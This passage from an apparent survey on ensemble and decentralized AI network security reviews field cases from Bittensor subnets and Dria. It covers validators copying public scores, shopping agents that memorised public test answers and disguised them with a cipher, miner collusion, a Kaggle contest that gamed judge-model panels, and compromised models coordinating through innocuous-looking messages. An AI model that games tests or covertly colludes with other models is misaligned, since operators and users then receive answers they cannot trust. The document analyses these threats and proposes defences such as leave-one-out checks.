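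A code review of another open network, Dria, found a similar weakness. Dria paid validators whose scores fell within one standard deviation of the average. CodeHawks' *Validation Scoring System Can Be Gamed by Malicious Validators* (2024) explains that the scores were public and had no deadline, so a validator could wait for the others and then match them. CodeHawks' *Single Generator/Validator Setup Can Be Exploited to Game the System* (2024) describes a simpler problem: the default settings used one model to answer and one validator to score it, so one person could register as both and give their own bad answer a high score. Reviewers found both weaknesses in the code and did not observe any attacks.

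### Models built to pass the test

Miners have also gamed the scores. One Bittensor subnet pays for AI agents that shop online. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the rankings. They recognised the public test questions, returned stored answers and scored above 90%. When the operators began to look for stored answers, some miners disguised them with a simple cipher.

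The operators then added a second round with new, hidden questions and a judge model that lowers an agent's score if its reasoning looks fake. In the first three contests, agents that did well on the public questions also did well on the hidden ones. Schilbe does not report how many cheats remained, and the judge model may be vulnerable to the attacks on judges described earlier. These miners cheated for money, but a member trying to cause wrong answers could use the same method to earn a high reliability weight.

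The company that runs subnet 1, Macrocosmos, argues in *SN1, Apex* that more complex scoring methods are more likely to be exploited. Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, describe the game with which it replaced explicit scores for text. Either a miner or a validator answers a question, and N other miners guess which of the two wrote it. Each correct guesser gets 1/N points. If c of them are right, the writer gets

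1 − c/N.

Miners earn points when their answers resemble those of validators, which are better because validators have more time and resources. The score doesn't measure correctness, so a miner that copied a validator's mistake would also score well.

Quinque and colleagues also argue that miners have no lasting reason to collude. In their calculations, colluding miners earn more than they would if nobody colluded, but miners outside the group earn even more, so members should want to leave. This argument does not apply to one person who owns many miners, because those miners cannot leave on their own and the owner still gains from sharing information among them. Macrocosmos has since run contests on subnet 1 with tasks that a program can score directly, such as the game Battleship.

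When someone finds a way to cheat, other participants can press the subnet's owner to fix it. Crucible Labs' *Dealing with Subnet Exploits* sets out one validator firm's policy. The owner should confirm the problem, stop new registrations (which also stops all payments), and document a fix. If the owner refuses, the firm withdraws its support. Validators can also cancel miners' pay by giving all their weight to the owner's account. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* describes this sanction as a critical means of limiting harm, but validators with enough stake to impose it could also use it against an honest subnet.

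### A public contest against judge panels

Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, ran a contest called *LLMs: You Can't Please Them All*. Entrants wrote essays for a panel of judge models and scored well when the judges disagreed about an essay's quality. The contest tested whether people could exploit differences between judges without seeing each judge's scores.

An essay that splits the judges would not necessarily win in an ensemble. Suppose three judges give it 9, 0 and 0. Its average is 3 and its median is 0, so an honest answer that gets a 6 from each judge beats it on both measures. The essay would win only if the system used the highest score. To win under the median, an attacker has to get high scores from most of the judges, which the contest did not reward.

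### Threat catalogues

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of groups of language models. They count a hostile participant as one of four positions an attacker can hold, and treat votes, consensus and final answers as a separate point of attack. They warn that shared models, shared sources or an attacker's influence can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. In one example, two compromised participants coordinate through messages that look harmless, so their agreement seems independent.

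In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list 193 threats in nine categories, one of which is the exploitation of trust between models. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats, and an expert reviewed them. They plan to separate threats that attackers already use from those that researchers have demonstrated or only expect, but they are still searching for evidence on each one. The count of 193 is therefore weak evidence of how many of these attacks work or how often they happen.

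The measurements for a member that inflates its confidence come from laboratory tests, such as the one by Lee and colleagues described earlier. Yang and colleagues also point out that a failure in a group of models does not prove that the group caused it. To establish the cause, researchers need to remove the interaction and check whether the failure disappears.

### What field evidence can and cannot show

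In the Bittensor cases, miners and validators manipulated the reward system to earn more. None of these cases is a documented incident of one model dominating the combined answer of a commercial product.

Still, systems in use provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because real attackers choose their own goals and keep adapting. The shopping miners changed their method after the operators started checking for it, whereas the attackers in Wolf and colleagues' tests never adapted to the defences. The copying validators exploited public scores combined with pay for agreement. Wang and colleagues note that attackers may know how a system combines answers if its developer publishes the rule for transparency. On Bittensor, everyone can read the rule. Field data can also show how often people attempt an attack and whether it is worth the cost.

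A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that commercial products are safe. Their operators choose the models, so few attackers may have had a chance to capture an answer. A captured answer also looks like an ordinary mistake, and a company has little reason to publicise one. If an operator detected and reported 5% of captured answers, each independently of the others, there would be a 36% chance that none of the first 20 were reported.

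Random checks help only if there are enough of them. If an operator checks 1,000 answers and finds no captures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. An attacker who targets a few important questions could stay far below that rate.

An operator could get better evidence by storing every member's output and, for a sample of questions, regenerating the final answer with each member removed in turn. If removing one member repeatedly changes a wrong answer to a right one, that member has too much influence, whether it is hostile or just mistaken. The last model's answers can vary by chance, so the operator would need to run each version several times.
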